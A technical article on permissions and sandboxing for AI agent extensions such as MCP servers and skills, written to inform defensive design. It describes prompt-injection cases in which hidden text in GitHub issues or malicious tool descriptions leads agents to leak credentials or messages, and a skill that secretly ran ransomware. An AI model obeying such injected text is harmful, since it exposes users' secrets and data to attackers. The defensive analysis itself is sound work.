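# Capability-based permissions and sandboxing for agent extensions

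## What an agent extension can reach, and what a capability is

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and picks the next step. An agent program runs the model in this loop and carries out its tool calls. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are agent programs for software developers. All three load agent extensions, which are packages that a user installs separately to add tools, code or instructions. Extensions let an agent do work its makers never planned for, but they also bring code and text from strangers onto the user's machine, usually with every right the user has there.

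Permissions define what an extension may access, and sandboxing enforces those limits. Someone, normally the extension's author, writes a declaration listing the accesses the extension needs. A person or a policy approves some of them, and each approved access is a grant, such as read access to one folder. A sandbox, an environment in which something outside a program limits what that program can reach, then restricts the extension to its grants. Phones and web browsers have worked roughly this way for years. Agents make this harder because part of an extension may be prose that a model follows, and because a model can treat almost any text it reads as an instruction.

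### Kinds of extension and whose rights they use

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format through which programs offer tools to an agent. A program that does this is called an MCP server, and it often runs on the user's own machine as a child process of the agent program. An operating system normally gives a child process the rights of the account that started it, and the developer blog den.dev notes that most users run local servers under their own account. The protocol doesn't isolate servers, so a local server can do whatever the user can do unless the agent program or the user isolates it. Red Hat sensibly advises users to put local servers in a sandbox, but this leaves the work to whoever installs them.

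A remote MCP server runs on its operator's computers and cannot open a file on the user's disk, but it can reach the user's accounts through the access that the user grants. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance document from the US National Security Agency, gives the server for the code-hosting site GitHub as an example. Users grant it blanket access to act for them, so its tools may read and write both private and public repositories, and a compromised tool could copy private material into a public one.

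Any MCP server, local or remote, also sends text to the model. The same document describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already had a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server had no access to WhatsApp, but its tool descriptions steered the agent into exposing the user's messages through the trusted server.

A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. A skill without scripts starts no process, so it has no operating-system rights of its own. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes installation as giving such a skill the authority to direct the agent, without adding any privilege the session did not already have. But if the agent has a shell, a tool for running arbitrary commands, the skill's text can cause it to run nearly any command the user could type.

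*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skill loads. At start-up, the model receives only the name and description of each skill. When a request seems to match, it reads the full instructions, and if those call for a bundled script, it runs the script through the shell. The script's output enters the model's context (the text the model can read), but its source never does. The script's rights depend on where it runs. The same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service and with the user's full local rights under Claude Code, which has since added optional isolation.

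Hooks are commands that the agent program itself runs at fixed moments, such as before every tool call, whether or not the model requests them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that command hooks run "with your full user permissions". A hook can also answer a permission prompt in the user's place. A code repository can include hooks in a settings file, so some reach the user without anyone installing an extension. In an interactive session, Claude Code runs these only after the user accepts the folder as trusted, but in a scripted session it runs them without asking.

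In current coding agents, a plugin is a bundle of such parts, and each part keeps the rights it would have had alone. The word used to mean something narrower. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, ran on the plugin provider's servers and could perform only the operations listed in a reviewed manifest. Li and colleagues consider them the only widely deployed extension mechanism whose manifest limited what an extension could do. They were hard to write and few people used them, and the mechanisms that replaced them gain flexibility by dropping much of that restriction.

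### The changelog extension

A small extension might draft a changelog, a file that lists what changed between versions of a program. To do this, it reads the code repository in the workspace, the folder where the agent is meant to work. It uses an access token to fetch the titles of pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from api.github.com. It then writes CHANGELOG.md and calls the agent's git tool to commit the file, which records it in the project's history.

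Suppose that it is a local MCP server on a developer's laptop. Its code has no direct line to the git tool. It returns a piece of text that requests the commit, the model reads the text, and the model makes the call. With no restriction in place, the gap between what the extension needs and what it can reach looks like this:

| | Needed for the job | Reachable without restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | The repository | Every file the developer's account can read, including other projects, SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser data |
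| Writing files | CHANGELOG.md | Every file the account can write, including source code, shell start-up files, other extensions and the agent program's settings |
| Network | api.github.com | Any host on the internet, plus services on the company network and on the laptop itself |
| Credentials | A token that can read one repository's pull requests | Everything the supplied token allows, and any other key the extension finds on disk or in its environment variables |
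| Programs | Its own runtime | Anything the developer can start, including installers and scheduled jobs |
| The agent's tools | One git commit of one file | Any tool the model can be led to call, the shell among them |

Many agent programs load standing instructions at start-up from files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Li and colleagues point out that an extension with write access to one of these files can edit it to change the agent's behaviour in later sessions, even if the extension isn't used in them.

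The extension is still bound by the limits of the account it runs under. It cannot read another user's private files or replace system programs unless it can easily get administrator rights, which is sometimes possible. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an installation script from a real skill that tests whether the administrator command `sudo` works without a password and, if so, uses it.

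### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The right-hand column of the table lists a program's ambient authority, the rights that it has because of who runs it and can use merely by naming a resource. An ordinary program opens a file by passing the operating system a path, which is just a string of characters. The system checks whether the account may read the file, but not whether the program needs it for its job or where the program got the path.

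Security engineers have long countered this with the principle of least privilege, under which a program holds only the rights its task requires. The changelog extension would hold only the rights in the middle column. The principle limits how much a program can do, but it doesn't solve a second problem, in which a program has a legitimate power and uses it for the wrong party.

Norm Hardy named that problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The operators had given it permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system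 allowed the write.

The compiler was a deputy for both the operators and the user, and it could not link each file it opened to the party whose right it was using. A check inside the compiler for forbidden names would have caught this case, but the programmer would have had to foresee every such name. Agents have the same problem on a larger scale. The model takes requests from the user, from skills and from whatever it reads, and it acts on all of them with one set of rights.

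### Capabilities in the strict sense

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. This sense of the term goes back to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). A program can use the capabilities it holds and pass them to other programs, but it cannot make one by guessing a resource's name.

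In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro argued against the common view that capabilities are just access lists written the other way round. In a capability system, a program can't name a thing without also holding authority over it, and it has no background pool of rights to fall back on. With capabilities, the user of Hardy's compiler would pass it a reference to an output file, and the compiler would use its own, separate reference for the statistics. A user without a reference to the billing file would have none to pass, and so couldn't trick the compiler into writing to it.

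Unix systems have had something close to this since the beginning. Suppose the step that writes the changelog comes in two versions. The first receives the text "CHANGELOG.md" and asks the operating system to open the file with that name. The system checks the account's rights and allows the request, as it would also allow a request to open the developer's cloud credentials. The second version receives a file descriptor from the program that launched it, which has already opened CHANGELOG.md for writing. A file descriptor is a small number that refers to an entry in a table the kernel keeps for each process. The step can write to descriptor 3 without naming the file, but an attempt to write to descriptor 4 fails because the table has no entry there.

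On an ordinary Unix system, the second version could still open other files by name, so it has ambient authority as well as the descriptor, which is a capability. Capsicum removes that ambient authority. Robert Watson, Jonathan Anderson and colleagues presented it in *Capsicum* (2010), and it became part of the FreeBSD operating system. A process makes a system call to enter capability mode, which it cannot leave. The kernel then refuses requests that rely on global names, such as opening a file by its full path or connecting to a new network address. The process keeps the descriptors it holds, each with its own limits (read but not write, for example), and it can open files beneath a directory for which it holds a descriptor.

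A changelog extension built this way would start with the repository open for reading, CHANGELOG.md open for writing and a connection to api.github.com. If some text then caused its code to look for an SSH key, the code couldn't read the key, because a file path alone would not give it access.

### Named permissions, and what they keep

Most of what agent software calls a capability isn't one in the strict sense. The sample skill that Liu and colleagues print to show the format lists its permissions as `file_read` and `shell_execute`, which name classes of action and apply to the extension as a whole. Android permissions work the same way. Once a user lets an app read contacts, it can read every contact, at any time and for any reason. Android's photo picker is nearer the strict sense, because it gives an app references to the pictures the user has just chosen, and the app needs no permission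 for the rest. Research on skills adds a third usage, found in the work of Pandey and colleagues, in which a capability is any action that a package shows signs of being able to perform.

A named permission does not tie each right to a specific request. An extension with permission to write anywhere in the workspace can still be a confused deputy, tricked into writing to any file there. Nobody can lend it such a permission for a single call and have it expire afterwards. Broad permissions, such as permission to run shell commands, are worse. Shell commands can read and write files and open connections, so this permission covers most of the others.

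Permission lists still keep much of the benefit of capabilities. A person can read a short list before installing an extension, and a mechanism outside the extension can enforce it, which limits the damage the extension can do. When the permissions are narrow, such as write access to one path and network access to one host, the practical result is close to what Capsicum would provide, even though the program still names its resources and a separate mechanism checks those names.

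That last condition matters most. Pandey and colleagues contrast skills with Android, where earlier research found that developers typically requested more permissions than their apps used. Of 770 skills that declared any tools, 59% listed less than their contents could do. An Android app cannot use a permission it has not requested, so its developer tends to request too many. The skill field restricts nothing, so leaving something out has no consequences for the author.

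Strict capabilities would limit the damage from an agent's mistakes but would not prevent them. A model that holds references to only forty files can't expose any others, but it still chooses among those forty based on text and can hand over the wrong one.

### Three ways an extension does harm

The threat model assumes that the operating system, the agent program and the model's maker can be trusted. An attacker can publish an extension, change one after people have installed it, or write text that an agent will later read. A restriction that works well against one of these attacks may work poorly against another.

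**A malicious extension.** Liu and colleagues describe how, in December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks built a skill that was advertised as a GIF maker but downloaded and ran ransomware. Whoever writes such an extension also writes its declaration, and will ask for whatever looks plausible. This case also includes honest extensions that later change owner or behaviour. A user's approval of a skill applies to its identity, not to the version the user saw, so it also covers later edits. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 skills whose marketplace entries pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories that a stranger could have taken over by registering the old account name. The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration exploited the same gap by showing a harmless tool description at installation and swapping in a hostile one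 after its second use.

An extension can be honest but faulty. The changelog extension might get the repository's root directory wrong and overwrite another project's file, or print its token in an error message that the model then repeats elsewhere. It might depend on a library without pinning the version, so a bad release could reach the developer's laptop without warning. In the sample of 1,218 skills that Liu and colleagues sorted by category, unpinned versions were the most common weakness, with 156 cases. A faulty extension's declaration is still sincere, and even a coarse limit prevents much of the damage.

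An extension that works correctly can still expose an agent to prompt injection, which is text in material the model reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Anyone can propose a change to a public repository and choose its title, and the changelog extension correctly fetches and returns that title. If the title contains an instruction and the model obeys, the agent may run a command or read a credentials file through its own tools. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar scenario. A developer asks an agent to summarise recent GitHub issues, one of which contains hidden text directing it to send away the developer's cloud credentials and delete the repository's history, and the logs record these actions as ordinary tool calls.

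In this third case, the extension's process may always stay within its permissions. Even a perfect sandbox around it would not prevent the harm, because the extension acts through the model, which calls the agent's own tools. Any scheme that restricts only the extension's own code has this gap.

### How common unsafe extensions are

The most cited figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills for at least one vulnerability. That figure mixes the first two kinds of harm, because it counts deliberate malware, careless code and merely risky patterns together. Only 5.2% of the skills showed the severe patterns that suggest intent. About 87% of the detector's flags were correct when checked against 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. The odds of being flagged were about twice as high for skills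 with scripts as for instruction-only skills.

Later work suggests that no single rate is reliable. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the scanners used on the marketplaces ClawHub and Skills.sh and found that they flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. The team then paired flagged skills with their source repositories and checked whether the surrounding project explained the suspicious behaviour. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairings (0.52%) stayed suspicious. That figure covers only skills that had already been flagged, so it does not directly measure how common malicious skills are overall, and a patient attacker could build a project to match the skill. The sample also left out ClawHub, where malicious skills are well documented. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent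 Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 76 there by hand, counting republished copies separately.

For designing permissions, measuring what a skill could do is more useful than measuring whether it appears hostile. Pandey and colleagues assessed the two separately in a scan of 6,309 marketplace listings in July and August 2026. They judged 5.4% malicious or suspicious, and about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly published attack tools. But 70% of all listings had at least one consequential power. Half could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could access credentials. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because the company behind the study built the scanner and nobody outside has checked its labels. Still, modest labelling errors could not explain the gap between 5% and 70%. The scanner found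 no sign of malice in four in five of the listings it placed in its two highest bands of exposure. A marketplace that screened only for bad intent would admit all of these without limiting what they could do.

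## Writing the declaration of what an extension needs

Limits on an extension are based on a declaration of what it needs to do. To write the declaration, an author lists the extension's actions, matches each to a term in a fixed vocabulary, narrows each term to a path, host or variable, and marks the accesses that the extension can work without. The vocabulary has to be fixed because a program will enforce the declaration, and a sandbox can't act on a phrase like "needs to see the project".

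### From actions to terms

The declaration should list the specific actions the code takes rather than the extension's general purpose. For example, an extension that drafts a changelog might read the repository, read an access token from an environment variable, connect to api.github.com, write CHANGELOG.md and ask the agent to commit that file. The list should also include what the extension's libraries do. One of them might send usage statistics to its maker without the extension's author knowing.

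In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) present a research framework with two parts. AgentManifest is a vocabulary for declaring what an MCP server needs, and AgentBox runs each server in a container that enforces the declaration. They derived the vocabulary from 16 use cases, Android's permissions and the macOS consent model, in which the system prompts the user before an app accesses resources such as the camera. Android's permissions would not have been enough alone, because they don't cover reading environment variables or opening a shell, and desktop extensions often do both.

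The terms fall into five groups: files, the underlying system (such as environment variables and running commands), the network, peripherals such as the camera and screen, and a remainder that includes location, notifications and the clipboard. The published table has 18 terms, but the evaluation counts 17 for each server. Bühler and colleagues let enforcement software treat writing and deleting files as one permission. Merging those two would give 17, though the researchers don't say that this explains the difference.

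AgentManifest has terms for four of the changelog extension's five actions. It has no term for the commit, because it covers the machine's resources but not the agent's own tools. A complete declaration needs an extra term to cover the commit.

### From terms to concrete permissions

An AgentManifest declaration normally contains only general terms, and the concrete values come later. Bühler and colleagues give the example of an agent that documents a codebase using two MCP servers, one for files and one for fetching web pages. The file server's manifest lists reading and writing without naming a folder. When the agent first runs, the user approves reading the codebase and writing the README file. The fetching server's manifest lists outgoing network access, and the user supplies the address of the documentation site. If the agent tries to add a kind of access that the manifest lacks, the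 framework stops the run. Permissions can therefore differ from one run to the next, but only within the kinds of access the manifest lists.

The split makes sense for folders, since an author can't know where a stranger keeps a project, but less sense for hosts, which the author usually knows. Bühler and colleagues reproduce code from a malicious Google Maps server that starts with the address `maps.googleapis.com`, then assembles a different one, 35.34.36.78, from a list of character codes. An honest version would have the same general declaration, "outgoing network access", so only a declaration that names the host would distinguish the two. AgentManifest allows authors to put such fixed values in the manifest, and an author who knows a value should put it there rather than leave the user to guess.

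The changelog extension's declaration could look like this. The format is illustrative. The terms come from AgentManifest, without their common prefix, except for `agent.tool`, which fills the gap described above.

```yaml
name: changelog
version: 1.0.0
purpose: Draft CHANGELOG.md from the repository and its pull requests

required:
  - access: filesystem.read
    path: ${workspace}
  - access: filesystem.write
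    path: ${workspace}/CHANGELOG.md
  - access: network.client
    host: api.github.com
    port: 443
  - access: system.env.read
    variable: GITHUB_TOKEN

optional:
  - access: agent.tool
    tool: git.commit
    path: ${workspace}/CHANGELOG.md
    without_it: The user commits the file by hand
```

The name and version tie the list to one release, so a reviewer can compare it with the next release's list. No program enforces the purpose line, but the reviewer can use it to check whether the accesses listed below it fit the stated purpose.

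The widest entry is read access to `${workspace}`, a placeholder for whichever folder the user has opened. The extension needs this access to look up the current version number, which different projects keep in different files. If it needed only the commit history, it could request just the `.git` folder and the old changelog. Access to the whole workspace also lets the extension read passwords in a `.env` file if the developer keeps one in the project.

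The extension has write access only to CHANGELOG.md, so it has to write the file in place. Many programs save a file by writing a temporary copy and renaming it over the original, which requires write access to the folder.

The network entry names one host and the port for encrypted web traffic. This still allows more access than the extension needs, because the same host serves every repository on GitHub and accepts changes as well as reads. The developer should therefore limit access further by creating a token that can read only this repository's pull requests. The declaration names the variable that holds the token, not the token itself. One maintainer who reviewed a generated AgentManifest declaration asked for this kind of entry, arguing that a server should get only the variables it uses, not the whole environment.

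The commit is optional because the extension is still useful without it. Other maintainers suggested marking required and optional accesses separately, which allows a stricter sandbox. Without that distinction, a user who objects to one entry must either accept the whole list or give up the extension.

The declaration leaves out shell access, because the extension reads the project's history with a library instead of starting git. It also leaves out the language runtime and the system libraries that any program must read, because sandboxes usually provide those by default.

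An author can write the same needs more compactly in the notation of capgate, a small experimental tool that turns declarations into sandbox settings. In the documentation reproduced on Pkg Stats' *capgate* page, `fs:read:/workspace/**` means reading a folder and `net:connect:api.github.com:443` means reaching one host. The project tested capgate on ten real servers and found some needs that a sandbox can't enforce. For example, a server for the PostgreSQL database comes with a promise that every query runs in a read-only transaction, but this happens inside the server and its database, where the sandbox can't observe it. capgate lists such a promise in its output as an assertion, so that readers don't mistake it for a restriction the sandbox enforces.

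capgate's documentation also warns that enforcement can be looser than the text. The sandbox tool bubblewrap makes whole folders available to a program and knows nothing of patterns. If an author asks for `src/**/*.ts`, meaning only the TypeScript files under `src`, a sandbox that works by folder has to open all of `src`. And capgate merges the needs of a server's tools into one policy, so if one tool writes to a folder, every tool in that server can. A reviewer who approves the narrow line may be granting more than it appears to contain.

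### How little a broad term tells a reviewer

Bühler and colleagues took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from the directory PulseMCP, managed to download 296, and had language models write an AgentManifest declaration for each from its code and documentation. Outgoing network access appeared in 83.1% of the declarations, reading environment variables in 79.6%, reading files in 74.1% and writing files in 49.3%. The researchers did not measure what the servers did while running.

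When so many servers declare the same broad terms, those terms do little to distinguish one server from another. The shares imply that at least 57% of the servers declared both network access and file reading, which are all a program needs to read an SSH key and send it away. The changelog extension would declare all four common terms, and a credential thief could do the same without looking odd.

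Broad terms are more useful when a declaration leaves them out. About one server in six didn't need outgoing network access, so a sandbox can block it for those servers without breaking them. Half didn't need to write files. Rare terms also help, because so few servers run commands or use peripherals that a changelog tool that requested camera access would stand out.

To find out whether AgentManifest lacked anything, Bühler and colleagues repeated the exercise with Android's full permission list instead. A few servers were assigned phone permissions, such as reading text messages, but these were mistakes. The servers used a developer tool to control a phone attached to the computer, which amounts to running shell commands, and AgentManifest has a term for that. The researchers conclude that the vocabulary captures everything that real servers use.

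The test supports a weaker claim because it could only reveal needs that Android has a name for, and Android has no name for asking an agent to call its git tool. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the list may not be exhaustive. The comparison also shows how much the percentages depend on wording. With Android's term for reading shared storage, the share of servers counted as reading files dropped from 74.1% to 50.3%, although the code was the same.

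### Generating a declaration from the code

Few existing extensions come with a declaration, and their developers have little reason to write one. Bühler and colleagues built AgentManifestGen, which drafts one from a server's code and documentation. A smaller model, gpt-5-mini, examines the repository five times and each time proposes a list of terms with a reason for each. A larger model, gpt-5, then reads the five lists alongside the code and writes the final version. Ordinary software rejects any term outside the vocabulary. The repeated runs seem mostly to remove unnecessary entries. Generating declarations for all 296 servers under both vocabularies cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per declaration.

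The generator skips dependency files to keep the amount of text manageable, so it can miss an access that happens only inside a library. It can help honest developers draft a declaration, but a hostile author can manipulate the result because the generator relies on the author's own code and documentation.

The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on maintainers' replies. Bühler and colleagues opened an issue on each of 96 popular servers, attached the generated declaration and asked whether it was correct and complete. About 71 of the issues (74%) got no answer. Maintainers accepted 17 declarations, rejected 4 and were still discussing another 4. The 80.9% appears to be 17 out of 21, which excludes the 4 still under discussion. Counting those as not accepted lowers the figure to 68%.

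The sample of 21 is also small, and the maintainers selected themselves by choosing to reply. Even if they had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 60% to 92%. The paper's report that the generator missed nothing means only that no maintainer pointed out a missing entry. Some acceptances were a few words long, and it's hard to know how closely those maintainers had looked. The issues contained only general terms, so they don't show whether the generator can find the right path or host, which is the harder and more valuable part.

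In a second check, two of the researchers wrote declarations by hand for 48 of the servers, 24 each, taking an average of 20 minutes per server. With 17 possible terms for each server, there were 816 entries to compare. The generator matched the handwritten version on 787 of them (96.4%), and the two versions were identical for 28 servers. The generator did worst on a server called Clerk, where it missed four terms.

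Most of those 787 matches are probably terms that neither version contained. The four most common terms add up to only 2.9 per server across the full set of 296, so a typical declaration includes about three terms and omits about 14. On that estimate, a generator that returned a blank declaration for every server would score about 80%. The 29 mismatches are more informative. Of these, 23 were omissions, which would be around one in six of the accesses that the humans listed. That is hard to reconcile with the reported precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96, since a tool whose errors are mostly omissions should normally have lower recall than precision. Because only one person examined each server, nobody knows how often two careful people would have agreed.

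When a sandbox refuses everything the declaration leaves out, omitting a needed permission is safer than including an unnecessary one. The omission breaks the extension, so someone notices and the author adds the missing line. An unnecessary entry causes no failure, so it can remain for years. Omissions are still a risk, because an impatient user may switch the sandbox off when the extension breaks. A generated declaration is therefore a reasonable first draft, but someone should run the extension under it before publishing.

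### What skill formats can express

Skills have a shared format that several agent programs read, but it has no place for most of this information. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines six fields for the top of a SKILL.md file: name, description, licence, compatibility, metadata and allowed tools. None lists files, hosts or secrets. An author can write "requires access to the internet" under compatibility, but that field is free text of up to 500 characters. The official checking tool tests whether the fields are valid and follow the naming rules. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified", and the allowed-tools field he used as an example is still marked experimental.

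That field looks most like a permission list, but it names the tools that are pre-approved to run, not the resources they may use. grith's *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell* (2026) points out that `Read` does not specify which paths the skill may read, and that `Bash(git:*)` does not specify which repository, remote server or credentials git may use. grith sells a security product for coding agents, so it has an interest in highlighting this gap, but anyone can confirm the point from the specification. The company sketches a fuller declaration that lists paths, programs, hosts and named secrets. SkillGuard, a research framework, also gives skills a permission manifest.

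OpenAI's Codex reads the same format and adds an optional file, `openai.yaml`. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent Skills* documentation described three parts of this file, covering the skill's appearance, whether the model may start the skill unprompted, and the tools the skill depends on. The documented file had no permissions section.

Early in 2026, the Codex developers added a permissions section in a change titled *feat(skills): add permission profiles from openai.yaml metadata*. An author could list folders to read and write, request some macOS features, and turn network access on or off, but could not name specific hosts. Relative paths started from the skill's own folder, so `./CHANGELOG.md` would have meant a file inside the skill rather than the one in the user's repository. The change translated the declaration into sandbox settings but left enforcement to a later change. If the metadata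 file was missing or unreadable, Codex still loaded the skill, without a permission profile.

The meaning of a declaration then changed within weeks. In the original code, an empty permissions section produced a read-only sandbox. On 3 March, a change by Celia Chen (2026), recorded in the code history of *Agent IDE*, a fork of Codex, made an empty section equivalent to having none, so it no longer imposed any restriction of its own. Another change that month added a skill's permissions to those the session already had. A skill's scripts then ran with the session's rights by default, and declaring an access could extend them. Later in March the developers removed the macOS entries, which bolinfest (2026), in *permissions*, described as "a capability we no longer want to expose".

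Skill authors have no documented Codex format for declaring the permissions a skill needs. OpenAI's *Permissions* documentation describes profiles, such as read-only or workspace access, that users select or define in their own settings. These profiles can firmly restrict Codex, but they do not record what a particular skill needs.

Tank, a package manager for skills from February 2026, has a more precise format. Authors list the domains a skill may contact and the file patterns it may read or write, relative to the project folder. They also declare, with a yes or no, whether it may start other programs, and a yes covers every program on the machine. Tank rejects unknown fields and has no field for secrets, so the changelog extension could declare api.github.com but not the token it sends there.

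The formats differ most on the narrow items that make a declaration worth reading:

| The changelog extension's need | AgentManifest | Agent Skills | Codex skill metadata, early 2026 | Tank | capgate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | General term, folder set at run time | Free text | Paths, relative ones starting in the skill's folder | Patterns within the project | Folder path |
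| Write CHANGELOG.md | General term, file set at run time | Free text | Paths, relative ones starting in the skill's folder | One file | One file |
| Reach api.github.com | General term, host set at run time or in the manifest | Free text | Network on or off | One domain | One host and port |
| Read GITHUB_TOKEN | General term, variable set at run time | Free text | No term | No term | One variable |
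| Request one git commit | No term | Tool pattern, as pre-approval | No term | No term | No term |

### Declarations that nothing enforces yet

Tank uses a skill's declaration in several ways before the skill runs. The installer shows it to the user and prompts for confirmation. A project can also set a permission budget, and according to Tank's overview the installer blocks any skill that exceeds it. A scanner compares the declaration with the code and reports undeclared network access as a serious finding. Adding a permission requires a new major version, which makes it harder to add one unnoticed in a routine update.

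None of this restrains a skill once it is running. Tank's permissions page states, "Skills are trusted to honor their declared permissions," and run-time enforcement is planned for version 2.0. Another page of Tank's documentation describes the same enforcement in the present tense, with skills running in isolated processes. The first page is more believable because it marks each of the four permission types as planned and explains how the developers intend to build the missing part. The project was still active on 20 May 2026, when the open-source index Ecosyste.ms recorded its latest change.

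The planned design would replace the file and network functions of Python and Node.js with versions that check the declaration first. This might catch a careless script, but it would not cover a skill made only of instructions, which has no code to intercept.

Until the declaration is enforced, a user who sees a single host listed under "Network" when installing a skill may reasonably assume that the skill can't contact any other. The scanner partly supports that assumption, but it is hard for a scanner to detect an address that a program assembles from character codes, as the fake Google Maps server did.

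Tank tries to reward accurate declarations through a security score out of ten, but its rules don't always do so. A skill gains a point for declaring at least one permission, so a text formatter that accurately declares none misses that point. A skill gains two more points if its declaration covers everything the scanner finds in the code, even if it also includes far more permissions than the skill needs.

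## Turning a declaration into approved permissions

A declaration gives an extension no rights until someone approves it. The approver can be the user, an administrator or a reviewer at the registry that distributes the extension. Each knows something the others don't, so it makes sense to divide the decisions among them.

### Who approves, and when

The user knows the task and which files are private, but may not be able to judge a technical request. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), Claude Code lets users approve individual commands because most of them are developers who can read a shell command. For Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, Anthropic argues that administrators should set a fixed boundary instead, because users shouldn't have to judge a line of shell code that finds and deletes files.

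An administrator decides once for a whole organisation and can refuse permissions that a hurried employee would accept. But administrators know less about the work, so their limits will sometimes block a legitimate task, and someone then has to handle the complaint.

A registry reviewer can read an extension's code, compare it with the declaration and spare thousands of users the same work. But the reviewer can't approve a specific folder, because only the user knows where the project is. A review can also go out of date. Anthropic notes that the operator of a remote MCP server can change the server's behaviour at any time after approval. The company therefore keeps reviewing the servers in its own directory, and it advises people to treat others as untrusted and try them on fake data first.

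The timing of a permission request also matters. At installation, the user sees the whole list of requests and can still choose a different extension, but has no task in mind yet and mostly wants to finish installing. At first use, the task helps explain the request and the user can pick the actual folder, but the prompt interrupts them, and their answer stays in force for later tasks. Asking at every use ties the decision to the exact action, but the repeated interruptions use up the user's attention.

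### The changelog extension's grants

The changelog extension's five requests are best approved at different times. The host is the same for every project, so the user can approve it at installation. The user can't approve the folder until the extension first runs in a project. The commit contains new text each time, some of it written by strangers, so the user should see the change before approving it.

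| Declared need | Concrete grant | Who decides, and when | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the workspace | Read `~/code/shop`, except `.env` files | The user, on first use in that project | Until the user revokes it or an update asks for more |
| Write CHANGELOG.md | Write `~/code/shop/CHANGELOG.md` | The user, in the same prompt | Until the user revokes it or an update asks for more |
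| Reach api.github.com | Port 443 on that host | The user, at installation, if the administrator permits the host | Until the user revokes it or an update asks for more |
| Read GITHUB_TOKEN | That variable, holding a token that can only read this repository's pull requests | The user, on first use in that project | 30 days, when the token expires |
| Request a git commit | One commit containing only CHANGELOG.md | The user, at each commit | One call |

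A grant can be narrower than the request but never wider. Here the user has excluded `.env` files. The prompt should also describe what the grants allow in combination, because a user who approves file reading and network access on separate screens may not notice that together they let the extension send source code elsewhere.

Some current products make it hard to end a grant. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner report on their tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and their review of 21 research proposals. In Claude Cowork, they found no way to withdraw an agent's access to a folder except by using the operating system's controls or uninstalling the app. New sessions started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and kept theirs if the user reopened them. Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users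 change or revoke a permission later. An agent program should therefore keep a visible list of active grants that shows when each one expires and lets the user revoke it.

### How much attention people pay

When a user installed an app, Android used to list every permission the app requested, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues examined whether users paid attention to these permissions and understood them. They surveyed 308 Android users online, and they observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Android has since moved its most sensitive permissions to prompts that appear while an app is running.

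Claude Code launched near the opposite extreme. It could read files freely but needed approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic reports that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and showed signs of fatigue within weeks. The company then added an operating-system sandbox in which commands can write inside the workspace but have no network access by default. The sandbox cut prompts by 84%.

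Sixteen of every 100 prompts therefore remain. Users would previously have approved 93 of the 100 and refused 7. At the same rate, they would now approve about 15 of the 16 and refuse 1. But Anthropic doesn't give an approval rate for the remaining prompts, and it could be quite different because most of them are requests to go beyond the sandbox. If the 16 include all 7 requests that users would have refused before, users now refuse nearly half of the prompts they see.

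The 93% figure doesn't prove carelessness either, since a developer who tells an agent to run the tests should approve the command that runs them. The figure would be alarming if many of the approved requests were harmful, but Anthropic doesn't say how many were. It does report that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. These users have shifted some of their oversight from answering prompts to watching the agent, which works only if they notice a problem before the damage is done.

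For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are. Elsewhere in the survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% who said they read requests carefully.

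About 77% of the respondents look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, while 98% are more willing to grant read-only access. This is sensible for preventing accidental damage but much less so for preventing theft, which requires only read access. Although 62% of the respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, many of them may already have done so by granting read access to a folder that contains a password file.

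Approval prompts are often hard to judge even for users who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some overlap. One example is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

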